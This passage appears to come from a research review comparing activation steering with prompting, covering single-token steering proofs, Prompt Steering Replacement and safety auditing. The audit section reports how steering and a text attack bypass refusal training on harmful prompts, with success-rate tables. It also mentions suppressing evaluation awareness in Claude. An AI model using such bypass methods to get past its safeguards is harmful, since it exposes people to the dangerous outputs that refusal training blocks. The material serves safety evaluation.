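Their distance measurements are better evidence about whether a prompt can closely match a steered state, since they used vectors strong enough to change behaviour. None of the prompts they tried produced activations close to the steered ones. But distance alone can be misleading, because the effect of a difference in activations on the output depends on its direction as well as its size. A more informative test would also compare the next-token probabilities that the prompted and steered states produce.

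### One steered token and one added token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, identify a case in which steering and prompting have exactly the same effect on one part of a model. An attention block contains several heads, each of which computes a weighted average of information from the current position and earlier ones:

- head output = sum of (weight × value) / sum of weights

A token's value is the information it supplies, and its weight determines how much that information counts. Suppose two tokens have weights of 1 and 1 and values of 2 and 4. Adding a prompt token with a weight of 2 and a value of 7 gives an output of (2 + 4 + 14) / 4 = 5. Changing the second token's weight to 3 and its value to 6 gives the same output without the prompt token: (2 + 18) / 4 = 5.

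A single steering vector has to change both a token's attention weight and its value by the right amounts. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists if some direction changes the attention weight without changing the value. They consider one head in one layer and hold the other activations fixed.

The vector depends on the activation at the position where the head computes its output. It also works exactly for a family of other activations, and outside that family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts and more steered tokens add conditions. When Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, errors generally rose as they lengthened the prompt or steered more tokens. Matching a system prompt of several hundred tokens would therefore probably be much harder than matching a single word. They say they haven't shown the two methods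 to be equivalent across a whole model.

This result is compatible with the non-surjectivity theorem because the altered token can have an activation that no prompt produces, even when one head passes on the same information as it would with a prompt.

Zhu and Zhu also tested Prefix Steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a short span. They ran five tasks on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering one token often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to the model's general abilities. Steering had more effect than prompting on safety and on getting models to write mathematical answers as plain text. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, which the models may already tend to do.

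In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" after a single steered token, then refused without further steering. Later tokens may have attended to the altered activation, or the word "Sorry" may have been enough to make a refusal likely. Zhu and Zhu's experiments can't show which explanation is correct. If the opening words produce the effect, giving the same words to an unsteered model should reproduce most of it, which researchers could test. The opening words are a less convincing explanation for the formatting tasks, where the effect appeared only after the model had finished its reasoning.

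### How close can steering get to a prompt?

In Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), Heyman and Vandeputte treat a prompt as steering with a vector that can differ at every token. Adding the prompt's exact effect at each token would reproduce the prompted activations. Mishra and colleagues' result about divergence at the next token doesn't apply, because it assumes the same vector at every position.

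PSR only approximates the prompt's effect. Heyman and Vandeputte measure how well it does so by dividing the size of its error by the size of the prompt's effect. If a prompt shifts an activation by (4, 0) and steering shifts it by (3, 1), the error has a length of about 1.41, and dividing by 4 gives 0.35. The score is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for no steering.

For comparison, they also measured how much the activations differed between prompts that asked for the same trait in different words. In their main example, sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, steering with PSR on all layers produced activations closer to the original prompt's than a reworded prompt did, from layer 10 onwards.

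Methods that steered only one layer did much worse. At that layer their error rose above 1, so the activations were further from the prompted ones than with no steering. The error fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests the model partly corrected the change. For some formatting instructions, PSR's error hardly fell during training, possibly because a single direction per layer is too simple to represent them.

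These experiments look for steering that imitates a given prompt, but an auditor who starts with a steering vector needs to find a prompt that imitates it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) finds that inputs can reproduce the behaviour a steering vector causes, though how closely depends on the concept.

### Does steering activate concepts that prompts can't?

Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers behind the 512-concept study, told MIT News that their method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". If he means that steering creates activations that no prompt can produce, he is probably right, although Mishra and colleagues' theorems don't specifically cover vectors from a recursive feature machine. But even a vector too weak to change a single word of the output can create such activations, so they don't show that steering can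 produce answers that prompting can't.

If he means that steering produces behaviour that prompts can't, the claim is much harder to accept for most of these concepts, since the vectors come from prompts containing instructions to express them. Steering might express a concept more strongly or reliably than prompting, but showing that would require comparing it with the best prompt a search could find.

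In their introduction, Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate hidden knowledge with an earlier experiment on GPT-3.5. The model first responded that it didn't have the exact number of people who worked at the BBC, but gave the figure when asked indirect questions. This supports the view that models contain more information than their first answers reveal, but it also shows that a better prompt can sometimes elicit that information.

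The claim is more plausible for behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid. MIT News reports that strengthening a concept called "anti-refusal" made a model explain how to rob a bank. Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse such requests in text, but it may protect much less against changes to activations.

### What can an audit conclude?

Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text attack on 572 harmful prompts. The table gives the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase, so some answers counted as successes may not have been harmful. The last model had latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its activations.

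| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The text attack worked on 92.8% of prompts for one version of Llama 3 8B and on none for the other, but an auditor who used only steering would conclude that the two were almost equally unsafe. Success with steering is therefore weak evidence that customers of a closed model could prompt it to behave the same way. It matters much more for an open-weight model, which anyone can steer. Steering can also reveal that a model still has dangerous knowledge, if someone checks that the steered answers are correct.

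A failed prompt search doesn't show that a behaviour is unreachable. The score of 0% covers only one attack, and another might work. Mishra and colleagues also used GEPA, a prompt optimiser, to look for a prompt that would make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce a steered answer to a hacking request. The model refused the optimised prompt, yet the simple text attack got past refusal on 98.1% of harmful prompts for the same model. GEPA had a harder task, because it had to reproduce a particular answer, and the text attack controls how the model's reply begins, which not every service allows. Even so, an auditor who had stopped after GEPA could have badly underestimated the risk. The non-surjectivity theorem wouldn't have justified stopping, because it rules out reproducing the internal state with a prompt, but not the behaviour.

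Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to steering separately. Auditors should also measure how closely steered activations resemble those in real use, particularly when they use steering to simulate ordinary conditions. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude, for example, the useful question was how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. The steered activations didn't need to match those of a real conversation exactly, and almost certainly didn't. But if they differed from the activations in real conversations much more than those differed from one another, the extra misbehaviour could be an artefact of steering.
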